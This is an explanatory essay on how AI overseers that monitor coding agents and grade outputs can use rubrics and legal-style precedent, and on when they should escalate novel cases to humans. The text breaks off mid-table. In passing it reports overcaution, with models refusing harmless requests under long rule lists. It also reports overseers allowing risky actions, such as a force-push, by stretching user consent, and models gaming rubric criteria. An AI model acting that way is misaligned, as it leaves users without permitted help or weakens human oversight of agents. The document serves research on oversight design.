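# Rubrics as precedent: when an AI overseer should escalate a novel case to humans

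## What is an AI overseer doing when it treats past rulings as precedent?

An AI overseer is an AI system that evaluates the outputs or actions of other AI systems. Many overseers are large language models, which are called LLM judges when studied in this role. An overseer usually scores outputs against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It can also decide cases using precedents, which are past cases stored with the rulings people gave on them. Eventually it will meet a case that no stored criterion or precedent decides, which is called a coverage gap. It should then escalate, which means passing the case to a human instead of ruling on it. Coverage gaps are hard to notice because an overseer can nearly always stretch an old ruling to fit a new case.

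### Rubrics, and why an AI applies them

Rubrics come from education, where they turn a marker's general impression into criteria that another marker could apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It defines a rubric as an organised set of written criteria, split into independent units that an evaluator can check separately with repeatable results.

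In training, the overseer's score serves as a reward, and developers adjust the model so that it produces more of what scores well. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here s(c_k, x, y) is the response's score on criterion c_k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. A consideration that no criterion mentions has no term in the sum, so it cannot affect the score, but the formula still produces one. A response that did well on everything relevant can therefore get the same reward as one whose most important feature the rubric's writer did not anticipate.

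Overseers also grade finished systems, and even a fairly modest comparison can take thousands of judgments. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two LLM judges scored three AI research assistants on 65 questions. Each question had its own rubric, with 931 criteria in all, so the comparison took 5,586 judgments.

The third use is monitoring, where the overseer reviews an action before it happens. The clearest case is coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that oversees the company's own coding agent by allowing or blocking each of the riskier commands the agent proposes. The model checks the command against more than twenty blocking rules (such as those against mass deletion of cloud storage or searching credential stores for usable keys), then against a list of exceptions, and then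 checks whether the user authorised the action.

Volume is one reason to use an AI overseer instead of people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot from inside OpenAI, whose agent Codex has a similar reviewer. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may work freely. Without the reviewer, the remaining 720 would each have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

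The other reason is that people stop paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command per session. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the AI overseer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered fifty or more prompts. The company was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own at stake. These limitations don't explain the decline within a session as easily. People's attention also seems to depend on what they are asked to approve, since the same company's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits.

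These systems already return some decisions to humans. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent may also ask the user for permission after a single block. But all of these triggers require a block, so none of them fires when the overseer allows an action its rules weren't written to cover.

### Precedent in the common law

Courts have dealt with a version of this problem for centuries. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, judges make a good part of the law through their decisions, and later judges must respect those decisions. The usual justification is that a legal system should treat like cases alike.

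The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority that a past decision can have. A decision has theoretical authority if it is good evidence of the right answer. People who consult their own past choices normally treat them this way, and drop them if they come to think they were mistaken. A precedent has practical authority, which means it constrains a later court even if that court thinks it was wrong. Developers often put a few graded examples in an LLM judge's instructions to show it how to grade, which gives the examples theoretical authority at most. An overseer that treats past rulings as precedent gives them practical authority. It accepts that the people who made those rulings have settled the matter for cases of that kind, whatever it would have concluded by itself.

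Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which cases are "of that kind." In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee, who holds property on someone else's behalf, wrongly transfers it to a third person, who accepts it in good faith and pays nothing. The court orders the recipient to give it back. The ratio decidendi, Latin for "the reason for the decision," binds later courts. Here it is that someone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must return it. A later recipient also paid nothing, but she has since relied on the gift by using it as security for a loan. The wording of the old ruling fits her exactly, but the court may let her keep the property because she relied on the gift.

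A court distinguishes a precedent when it declines to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. The new ruling must keep the conditions of the old one and add to them, and it must still support the result that the earlier court reached. The court may not distinguish by pointing to something already present in the earlier case, since that would amount to saying the earlier court got it wrong. Within those limits, even a lower court, which cannot overrule a higher one, may distinguish the higher court's decisions, but it must otherwise follow them.

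How far a ruling reaches also depends on how broadly one describes the facts. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a court holds a manufacturer liable after a person falls ill from drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling could apply to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The outcome alone cannot settle which, so later courts look to the reasons given.

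*Riley v. California* shows what happens when a court skips that step. American police may search what an arrested person is carrying without a warrant, because the person might have a weapon or might destroy evidence. In an earlier case, *Robinson*, police had searched a cigarette packet. When police later arrested David Riley, they took a smartphone from his pocket and went through its contents. California's courts applied the broad terms of *Robinson*, and the Supreme Court reversed them (SCOTUSblog). A federal appeals court with a similar case looked at the purposes behind *Robinson* and declined to apply it to phones, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision. Chief Justice Roberts (2014) went back to the reasons for the rule. Data on a phone cannot hurt an officer, and the suspect can no longer delete anything once police hold the phone. A phone also holds far more of a person's private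 life than a pocket did, so police generally need a warrant to search one.

Sometimes there is no past ruling to follow or distinguish. Jacksonville University's *Legal Research*, a guide for students, defines a case of first impression as one that raises a legal issue on which the courts of that jurisdiction have never ruled. The court may look at decisions from elsewhere, which may persuade but do not bind it, and its own ruling then becomes a precedent. An AI overseer can ask the people whose rulings it is applying, which a judge in this position normally cannot do. It could spot the difference that matters, as a lower court would, and leave the decision to a human.

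### Two rulings and a new action

Suppose an overseer allows or blocks the actions of a coding agent, and holds two human rulings.

- **P1.** The agent deleted data at the user's request, with a backup in place. The human allowed it, because of the backup.
- **P2.** The agent deleted data at the user's request, in a way that affected third parties. The human blocked it, because of them.

The agent now proposes another deletion. The user has asked for it, there is a backup, and no third party is affected. But this deletion also involves credentials, the passwords and access keys that open other systems.

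If P1 is summarized as "deletions with a backup are fine", it covers the new action, but the reason behind P1 does not. A backup addresses the risk of data loss. It does nothing about a password that ends up readable in a log file, or a service that fails as soon as its key is deleted. P2 does not apply either, because the human blocked that deletion for its effect on third parties, and there are none here. So neither ruling decides the case. (AI-and-law research replaces this informal reading with exact rules about which facts make a precedent binding.) An overseer that allows the action because of P1 repeats the mistake of the California courts.

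If someone has given the overseer a rule to block actions involving credentials, perhaps it should block them. Without such a rule, an overseer that blocked them because credentials are obviously dangerous would be acting on its own opinion and presenting the result as an application of human rulings.

### Hard cases and new cases

If there were instead no credentials, and the backup were three weeks old and contained only some of the files, the case would still be difficult. But P1 would plainly apply, since the question would be whether such a backup is good enough. This is a case of ambiguity, meaning that it is hard under criteria that do apply. The credentials case is one of novelty, because no stored criterion applies to the feature that matters. Caputo (2026) notes a similar contrast in adjudication in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing judges with AI models. Precedent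 may support several possible rules equally well, or the new case may differ importantly from anything before it.

Both cases can justify escalation, but with the stale backup, the human only has to decide where a familiar line falls. With the credentials, the human has to decide whether they count at all, in which direction and how heavily, and the answer adds something new to the store. The overseer has some reason to hesitate over the stale backup, because both verdicts are plausible, but it may mistake the credentials case for an easy repeat of P1. A trigger that depends on the overseer doubting its own verdict might therefore catch the backup case and miss the credentials case.

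Missing information is a different problem from a missing criterion. If the overseer cannot tell whether a backup exists, it needs to find out, and a new ruling will not help. *Autorubric* covers roughly this situation with a "cannot assess" verdict, which a judge returns when a submission contains too little information to be tested against a criterion. The judge gives that verdict on individual criteria, so it cannot use the verdict to report that a criterion is missing.

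The line between ambiguity and novelty is not always clear. Suppose a deletion has a good backup but also affects third parties. Past rulings cover each fact, but their reasons support opposite outcomes, and neither ruling establishes which reason should prevail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a case legally indeterminate when the opposing considerations are equal or nobody can rationally rank them. This deletion is at least close to that. It is ambiguous because the criteria that apply to it conflict, and it is also a coverage gap because no stored ruling resolves the conflict.

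### Wrong commitment and needless escalation

An overseer can make two kinds of error here. It makes a wrong commitment when it applies a stored criterion or precedent that does not cover the case. It makes a needless escalation when it escalates a case that a stored criterion or precedent already settles. Both terms describe how the overseer handles the case, not whether the final verdict is right. An overseer that allows the credentials deletion by citing P1 has made a wrong commitment even if a human would also have allowed it.

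An error much like wrong commitment occurs in practice. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its overseer had allowed, and in most of them the overseer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. In one case, a user had said to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the overseer took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code. In other sessions, it relied on an earlier approval of a similar action. These were users' permissions, whereas P1 and P2 are reviewers' rulings, but the error is the same because the overseer found something that resembled an authorisation and did not check what it covered.

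Reducing an overseer's wrong commitments tends to increase its needless escalations, and vice versa. No two cases are identical, so an overseer that escalated at every difference would never make a wrong commitment, but it would send everything to a human. One that ignored all differences would never escalate. Any overseer between these extremes has to judge which differences matter, and it will sometimes be wrong, because some cases that past rulings decide will look strange and some that they don't decide will look routine. A more cautious overseer catches more of the real gaps but also escalates more cases that merely look odd. Only better judgment about which differences are relevant reduces both errors.

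The same mechanism appears in Anthropic's figures for a related pair of errors, blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. A fast first filter, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When the company added a slower second check on the actions the filter had stopped, harmless blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Misses could hardly have fallen, because the second check can only release actions that the filter stopped. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

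Needless escalations waste time and can also make people careless. By the end of a long session, the testers were blocking about one dangerous command in twenty. If other people respond the same way, an overseer that asks too often will get careless answers to the questions that needed a human. An overseer that asks too seldom leaves the stretched permissions in place. Anthropic tried to fix those by rewriting the overseer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

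## How do evaluators build up criteria, and do past rulings guide them better than written rules?

The overseer in the deletion example had two rulings, both made by a person. Working evaluators use far more material, and much of it now comes from software that turns expert answers, training records or reviewers' comments into criteria.

### How evaluators accumulate criteria

Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, start with a handful of questions that experts have already answered. A language model compares each expert answer with several answers from the model in training, and proposes rubric items that capture what makes the expert's answer better. Another model scores all the answers on each item, and the item earns a reward:

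reward = expert answer's score − average score of the other answers − a penalty for unstable scoring

Suppose the scores are stable and always 0 or 1. If the expert answer and one of four other answers meet a criterion, its reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The system files the criterion under a category, with its average reward and the questions that produced it. To write a rubric for a new question, the model draws on the better-scoring half of every category, so that a strong category does not crowd out a weak one.

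This reward favours criteria that separate the experts' answers from the rest, whether or not those criteria matter. On medical questions, some of the top-scoring criteria were to avoid markdown formatting and keep to one paragraph. A criterion that every answer already meets gets no reward, however important it is.

Xu and colleagues look for missing criteria by training the answering model to satisfy the stored ones, then checking how its new answers still differ from the experts'. One question concerned a man who had a stroke five hours earlier. The stored criteria covered formatting, brevity and putting the answer first, but not whether the answer explained, as the expert's did, why the recommended treatment suited this patient better than the alternatives. The system added that criterion once the trained model began producing detailed, plausible answers without the explanation. On medical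 questions, the trained model beat its starting version in 60.6% of comparisons with this step and 56.0% without it. The step made almost no difference on summaries of government reports. It also requires an expert answer to compare with, which an overseer facing a new case does not have.

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a longer record. At each training step, the system scores the model's responses with the current rubric. It then writes a diagnosis of each response, noting for instance whether the model is gaming a criterion, and summarizes the diagnoses for the whole batch. Before revising the rubric, it retrieves the last few summaries and searches the full record for similar problems and earlier fixes. It may then add, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria, and it stores a note of what it changed and why.

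The record helps somewhat. The trained model scored 41.1% on a test of hard science questions with it, compared with 39.2% when the system revised its rubric without any memory. Wu and colleagues also trained a model from scratch with the final rubric, and it did nearly as well as one trained with the changing rubric. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the criteria themselves rather than from revising them during training.

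A third approach infers criteria from reviewers' comments on documents. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn experts' comments into a rubric. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and where it stops applying, and includes some of the original comments as examples. The system tests the rubric by using it to predict the expert's comment on a given passage, and a judge model scores the match from 0 to 10. The system records which criteria it used for each prediction and revises the rubric in light of the misses. After ten rounds, it keeps the version that did best on a separate set of documents. For one reviewer of research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. The additions included misplaced content and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

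### What happens when nothing stored fits

None of the three systems has a step for withholding judgment. SibylSense creates a new category "if none fits", but only when it files a new criterion, not when it judges an answer. AMARIS can add a criterion after it detects a recurring failure, but by then it has already scored the responses that revealed the failure, because scoring continues under the current rubric while the revision runs in the background.

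Feedback-to-Rubrics comes closest. Its model must write exactly one comment on every passage but doesn't have to cite a criterion for it. A missing citation would be a natural sign of a gap in the rubric. The system records the cited criteria and uses them when revising the rubric, but it issues the comment whether or not the model cited any. If the model skips a passage, the program inserts a fallback comment.

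This is reasonable in training, where a missing score is a nuisance and the next revision may repair the rubric. An overseer that allows or blocks actions has less room for it, since a later revision does not undo a deletion. These systems therefore offer ways to fill gaps after the event, and leave open how to notice one in time. (Automated checks of whether a store covers a case are a separate line of work.)

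### Why written criteria leave gaps

More careful drafting would help, but some gaps in written rules come from language itself. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish words with several meanings from words with one meaning but a blurred edge. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" has no exact cutoff. They worry that a language model settles on one reading without showing that there were others. In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. Researchers who sort interview material by theme guard against settling on one reading too early by putting passages that fit nowhere in a temporary "miscellaneous" group. They return to these passages later and sometimes change the themes as a result. Gur-Arieh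 and colleagues warn that automatic sorting can displace that work.

Rules can also conflict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 was told that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These laws forbid a robot to let a human come to harm and otherwise require it to obey orders. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know this asked for the lobby. The model locked them in the lift for their safety. When it was later told that time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there now risked more harm than good. The laws don't specify how to weigh one harm against another, so the model used its own judgement.

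Graders also change their criteria as they see outputs, a pattern that Shankar and colleagues called "criteria drift" in 2024. If people find out what they care about only by looking at examples, a rubric written beforehand will miss some of it.

To measure how much interpretation varies, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models as rules of the form "your response must…". Five open models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about recognising universal equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, they disagreed in more than 85%. A single dissenter counted as disagreement, so in many of these cases four of the five judges may have agreed.

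Some of the disagreement may come from rules that had no bearing on the conversation. The conversations were a random sample, and when a user wants help with a spreadsheet, it is unclear whether the reply "clearly recognises" a right to equality. One judge may pass it because nothing is wrong, while another may fail it because it never mentions equality. If so, some of the apparent inconsistency in interpretation is a coverage gap that the judges had no way to report.

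Constitutional AI, the training method that these principles come from, has the same omission. A model criticises a draft response using a principle picked at random, and the drafting model then revises the response. He and colleagues point out that the method does not explicitly check whether the principle applies.

They also tried telling the judges how to read the rules, using twelve strategies adapted from legal interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy. But different strategies helped on different rules, and judges may agree on a reading that the rule's authors would not have chosen.

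### Building a store of judged cases

Past rulings avoid some of these problems because they record what people decided without requiring anyone to state a general rule. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed an early process for collecting such rulings and tried parts of it on requests for legal advice.

1. The researchers gathered 33 "seed" cases, many from an online forum where people ask legal questions.
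2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts identified the facts that would change how an AI system should respond. For a mobile game company that sells user data, these included where it operates and whether any players are children.
3. A language model wrote variations of each case by changing one of those facts at a time.
4. Members of the public would then rate possible responses to each case and correct variations that made no sense.

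Varying one fact at a time produces rulings on either side of a difference that matters, making it easier to tell later whether a new case falls between them. But Feng and colleagues expected cases on which people have no firm view to make weak precedents. A collection that leaves those cases out will have the fewest precedents where rulings are hardest to predict. The researchers were also still looking for a way to tell when they had collected enough cases.

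### Deciding from precedents

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether such a store leads to better decisions than written rules. Their method has three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** The system finds the 15 past cases whose wording is closest in meaning to the new one.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applying.
3. **Decide.** The system takes the most common ruling among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, the ruling of the nearest case wins.

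The researchers used two tasks. In the first, 35 people from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and the right answer was what the community's moderators had done. In the second, 60 people rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale. All of them had seen toxic posts before, and the researchers grouped them by whether they had also been targets. The right answer was the average rating that people with the same experience had given in an earlier study. The language model GPT-4 Turbo also did both tasks. For comparison, other participants and the same model worked from written guidelines.

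| Group | Gain for people (percentage points) | Gain for the model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Precedents improved accuracy in four of the five groups, for people and for the model. The samples were small, though. In the human part of the study, the r/Coronavirus result comes from a single batch of ten comments, and the r/Games result comes from two batches.

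After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own verdict, which they could base on anything. In the four groups where the binding method helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written guidelines. The gain apparently came from requiring the decision to follow from the past cases, rather than just from seeing them, which is the difference between practical and theoretical authority. In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern reversed, and free verdicts beat the guidelines by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators are lenient even about doubtful comments, which may leave precedents less to clarify. They did not test free verdicts with the language model, because the precedents would not all fit into its input at once, so the evidence that binding matters comes only from human participants.

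The method also produces a ruling when nobody marks any precedent. It treats all the retrieved cases as tied at zero votes and breaks the tie by adopting the ruling of the nearest one. So the system follows a case that the reviewer has just said does not apply.

This fallback would be a serious mistake for the deletion that involves credentials. A careful reviewer would mark neither P1 nor P2 as a precedent, because neither human considered credentials. If P1 is nearer, the system would then allow the deletion on P1's authority, despite the reviewer's finding that neither precedent covers it. Chen and Zhang do not report how often no precedent was selected. Their experiment needed an answer to every case, so a fallback made sense there. An overseer could use the same steps but escalate when no precedent is selected.

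That would work only if the selection step were strict, and the model's was not. Its instructions defined a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. Almost any two comments about the same video game meet that test. People got a stricter definition, under which a precedent had to support a similar decision because the circumstances were substantially alike. A model with the looser definition will seldom return an empty list, even when no past ruling covers the case.

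### Detailed safety rules or a few cases

Cases also did better than rules in a study of safety training. OpenAI trains some of its models to reason about a written safety policy before they answer, a method called deliberative alignment. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested two versions of this method on small open models. One version gave the models detailed rules covering twelve kinds of hazard. The other gave them brief principles, such as reflecting on social norms and the law, with a few illustrative cases.

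When placed in a model's instructions, the cases led to safer answers than the detailed rules in all three models tested. Deepthought-8B's harmfulness score was 7.02 with no safety instructions, 1.20 with the rules and 0.24 with the cases. LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.64 with no safety instructions, 2.28 with the rules and 0.00 with the cases, so the rules made its answers more harmful. The cases also did better than the rules under adversarial testing, although LLaMA-3-8B did best there with neither.

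The detailed rules also made every model less helpful with harmless requests. A model may refuse to tell a manager how to "eliminate" jobs at a company because the word resembles something on the list. Jin and colleagues think that long lists make models more likely to match requests against the listed hazards and overlook others. That would be a coverage gap, in which the model treats anything the rules don't mention as permitted.

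They then fine-tuned two of the models on 500 examples of reasoning, and the examples built from cases again produced safer and more helpful models than those built from rules. They later developed a reinforcement-learning method along the same lines. But the rule-based version was also longer, so some of the benefit may have come from dropping the long rules. The cases were also illustrations, and the model was not required to reach the same result in a similar case.

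### Evidence on the other side

Yoshida and colleagues found that their learned rubrics scored higher than simpler ways of reusing past comments. Copying the past comment that best matched a passage scored 1.58 out of 10 on average, while the refined rubric scored 4.93. Taken alone, those numbers suggest that distilling past judgments into criteria works much better than following the most similar past judgment.

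The details of the nine tasks weaken that conclusion. Only two had experts' own comments. For the other seven, a language model wrote the comments from an existing rubric. In six of those seven, each field had one rubric for all its documents. The table separates these groups, with the six averaged together.

| Method | Research proposals (human comments) | Essays (human comments) | Medical chats (generated) | Six expert fields (generated) | All nine |
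|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest comment | 0.71 | 3.01 | 0.20 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| No rubric or past comments | 3.00 | 7.98 | 6.62 | 1.41 | 2.90 |
| Give the model the three nearest comments | 3.05 | 8.39 | 7.08 | 2.88 | 3.97 |
| Refined rubric | 3.42 | 8.71 | 7.31 | 4.15 | 4.93 |

Copying a comment from a similar passage does badly almost everywhere, as expected, because a comment about one student's missing citation is rarely right for another student's text. A fairer comparison is with a model that reads the three nearest comments and then writes its own. The rubric's advantage over that model is large only in the six fields where the comments came from a shared rubric, which is where a method that looks for a shared rubric ought to do well. On the two tasks with human comments, the advantage is about a third of a point, and for research proposals that is within the variation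 between runs.

Another finding casts doubt on written criteria of every sort. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of what counts as unsafe. One definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information on a sensitive subject as unsafe, including questions about where to find support for self-harm. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%. With the standard definition, they were about as accurate as with no definition. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which now have newer successors.

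The judges seem to have understood the definitions. When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same prompts into "class 1" and "class 2" by the same criteria, the judges followed the altered definitions more than twice as well. Most judges also made no mistakes on prompts about sport when given the absurd rule that only ball sports are unsafe. They had trouble when a written rule conflicted with what training had taught them to regard as unsafe. A developer who tests a judge only on a conventional policy would never notice this problem, because the policy and the judge's training lead to the same answers.

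### What could reconcile the results

The studies compare different things. Chen and Zhang compared a group's past decisions with guidelines that were not derived from them. Both groups of toxicity raters worked from the same guidelines, although the groups were chosen because they rate posts differently, so the precedents held information that the rules lacked. Yoshida and colleagues gave both methods the same past comments and tested which form was more useful. Past rulings may well beat generic rules, and criteria distilled from those rulings may do as well as the rulings or better.

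The form of the answer also affects how easily a ruling can be reused. A moderator can apply "remove" unchanged to another comment, but a reviewer's remark usually has to be rewritten. An overseer that allows or blocks actions is more like the moderators in this respect, so precedent looks more promising for it than we would expect from the score of 1.58.

The judges' own tendencies may also explain part of the gap. If GPT-4 Turbo made little use of the written guidelines and applied its own standard for a bad comment, precedents would look better partly because the rules were never properly tested. With binding precedents, the model selects the relevant past cases, and a count of their rulings decides the verdict. Like the "class 1" and "class 2" labels, this reduces the influence of the model's own sense of what is acceptable. Some influence remains, because the model is shown how each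 past case was decided and could select those that match its own view. Learned rubrics may work for reviewers' comments because a preference about citations or tone seldom conflicts with anything a model learned in safety training.

Written rules can also include cases, as in Feedback-to-Rubrics, where each criterion contains some of the comments it came from. Keeping the original rulings helps an overseer notice gaps, because the full record preserves facts that a summary leaves out. Someone who condenses P1 into "deletions with a backup are fine" drops every fact that seemed unimportant at the time, including that no credentials were involved.

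None of these studies gave a model the same rulings once as a distilled rubric and once as binding precedents, and compared the verdicts. None of them included cases that the rulings left open and rewarded the model for declining to decide them.

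## How does AI-and-law research decide when a precedent binds?

Chen and Zhang's method takes a vote among the past cases that a person or a model has marked as relevant, but it gives little guidance on what makes a case relevant. Researchers in AI and law, who build computer models of legal reasoning, have worked on that question since the 1980s. Their early programs generated arguments for and against following a precedent. Later researchers defined when a precedent forces a decision, and a program can apply those definitions once someone has described the cases in the right terms.

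### HYPO and the closest precedent

Ashley and Rissland's *Compare and Contrast* (1987) described HYPO, a program that generated arguments about American trade-secret disputes. In these disputes, one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information.

Everyday similarity is a poor guide to which precedents matter. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, recalls a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car because all of them were dangerous in a way people could not see. An overseer that retrieved past cases by their wording could easily miss that connection.

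HYPO instead compares cases along dimensions. A dimension is a legally relevant aspect of a case that can favour one side more or less strongly. Each has prerequisites that determine whether it applies, and a few have a graded scale. For the dimension "secrets disclosed", the scale is the number of outsiders the plaintiff told, and the plaintiff's position weakens as the number rises. HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 cases, which was far too few cases for a statistical method to learn where on a scale plaintiffs start to lose, and lawyers do not reason that way anyway.

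The program ranks precedents by the dimensions they share with the new case. One precedent is more on point than another only if it shares every dimension the other shares, plus at least one more. In a dispute about rivets that Bench-Capon describes, one precedent shared three dimensions with the new case and another shared two. Neither outranked the other, because the second precedent's two dimensions were not both among the first's three. Several precedents with opposite outcomes can therefore be "most on point" at once. A search for the most similar text would rank one of them first and hide the disagreement.

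HYPO then builds an argument in three steps. Ashley and Rissland's example comes from a real dispute in which Crown Industries accused Kawneer of copying its power pack for automatic doors. Crown had already sold the packs to several shops and discussed them with outsiders.

1. **Cite.** For Kawneer, HYPO cites *Midland-Ross*, in which a plaintiff that had disclosed its secret to outsiders lost.
2. **Respond.** For Crown, HYPO distinguishes that case, because the plaintiff there had told 100 outsiders and Crown had told only a handful. It adds a counterexample, *Data General*, whose plaintiff told 6,000 outsiders and won.
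3. **Rebut.** For Kawneer, HYPO distinguishes *Data General*, because the outsiders in that case had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

HYPO can also change a fact to show how the argument would shift. If the outsiders who learned Crown's secret had promised to keep it confidential, *Data General* would become the most on-point case, and Crown's position would be much stronger. In the real case, the court relied on *Midland-Ross*, as HYPO did, and held that selling the packs had made the secret public.

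### CATO and the differences that count

Vincent Aleven built CATO with Ashley in the 1990s to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It replaces dimensions with factors. A factor is a type of fact that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. CATO describes 148 cases using 26 factors, 13 for each side.

The absence of a factor does not favor the other side. If the lack of something matters, that lack needs its own factor. CATO has one factor for plaintiffs who took adequate security measures and another for those who took none, and neither factor may apply to a plaintiff whose measures were weak.

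Factors make it easy to sort the differences between two cases. Suppose a plaintiff cites a precedent that an earlier plaintiff won. Only two kinds of difference help the defendant:

- the precedent had a factor for the plaintiff that the new case lacks;
- the new case has a factor for the defendant that the precedent lacked.

Any other difference leaves the plaintiff's case at least as strong as it was in the precedent, so it is not a ground for distinguishing. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) works through an example with two precedents and a new case called *Bribed*.

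| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Plaintiff | Security measures, deception by the defendant | Secret disclosed to outsiders, information available elsewhere |
| *NoMeasures* | Defendant | Defendant bribed an employee | Secret disclosed to outsiders, information available elsewhere |
| *Bribed* | Not yet decided | Security measures, defendant bribed an employee | Secret disclosed to outsiders, product can be reverse-engineered |

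The plaintiff in *Bribed* cites *Deceived*. The defendant points out that nobody was deceived in *Bribed*, and that a competitor could have learned the secret by taking the product apart. The defendant also cites *NoMeasures*, which, like *Deceived*, shares two factors with the new case. The plaintiff answers that the company that lost in *NoMeasures* lacked the security measures present in *Bribed*.

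The plaintiff still has to deal with the missing deception, and can use CATO's factor hierarchy to do so. The hierarchy has ordinary factors at the bottom, more abstract factors above them, and legal issues at the top, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret. Bribery and deception both fall under improper means. The plaintiff can therefore downplay the distinction by substitution, arguing that bribery shows improper means in this case just as deception did in the precedent.

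Another fact can also cancel a distinction between a case and a precedent. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) gives the example of a plaintiff who relies on a precedent about security measures but, unlike the earlier plaintiff, has disclosed the secret to outsiders. If the outsiders were under a duty of confidentiality, that may cancel the distinction, and the court decides whether it does.

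Both moves require the two factors to share an ancestor in the hierarchy, and they are more persuasive when that ancestor is close. If nothing in the same branch makes up for a difference, the other side can emphasise that difference. Bench-Capon shows that without the hierarchy, a program that only matches factors may offer the bribe as an answer to the point about reverse engineering, although the bribe concerns the defendant's conduct and reverse engineering concerns the value of the information.

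The same reasoning applies to deletions. If an agent proposes to delete data that has no backup but is in a test environment, an arguer could say that the test environment makes up for the missing backup, because both facts affect how much harm the loss would do. With credentials, the arguer should emphasise the difference, because nothing else in the case affects the same risk.

Downplaying a distinction might also lead an overseer to a wrong commitment. A test environment may well be as good as a backup, but no human has ruled that it is. This risk did not matter much in HYPO and CATO because, as Prakken notes, they generated debates and did not compute a winner, so a student or lawyer read the arguments and decided. An overseer that acts on its own needs to know whether the precedent leaves it any choice.

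### The result model

Horty (2025), in *The Logic of Precedent*, sets out formal models of how past decisions limit later ones. The simplest is the result model, which Horty now calls the a fortiori model. A precedent forces its outcome on a new case if two conditions hold:

- the new case has every factor that favoured that outcome in the precedent;
- the new case has no factor against that outcome that the precedent lacked.

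Let W be the precedent's factors for the winning side and L its factors for the losing side. Let W′ and L′ be the new case's factors for the same two sides. The precedent forces its outcome on the new case when W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L, where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

These conditions rule out the two kinds of distinction that CATO's students learn to look for, so on this model a precedent binds when nobody could distinguish it. The arguer cannot make up for a weaker case by substitution or cancellation. *Deceived* therefore does not force a win for the plaintiff in *Bribed*, however similar bribery and deception may seem.

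To apply the model to the coding agent, we need a list of factors.

| For allowing | For blocking |
|---|---|
| a1: the user asked for the action | b1: the action deletes data |
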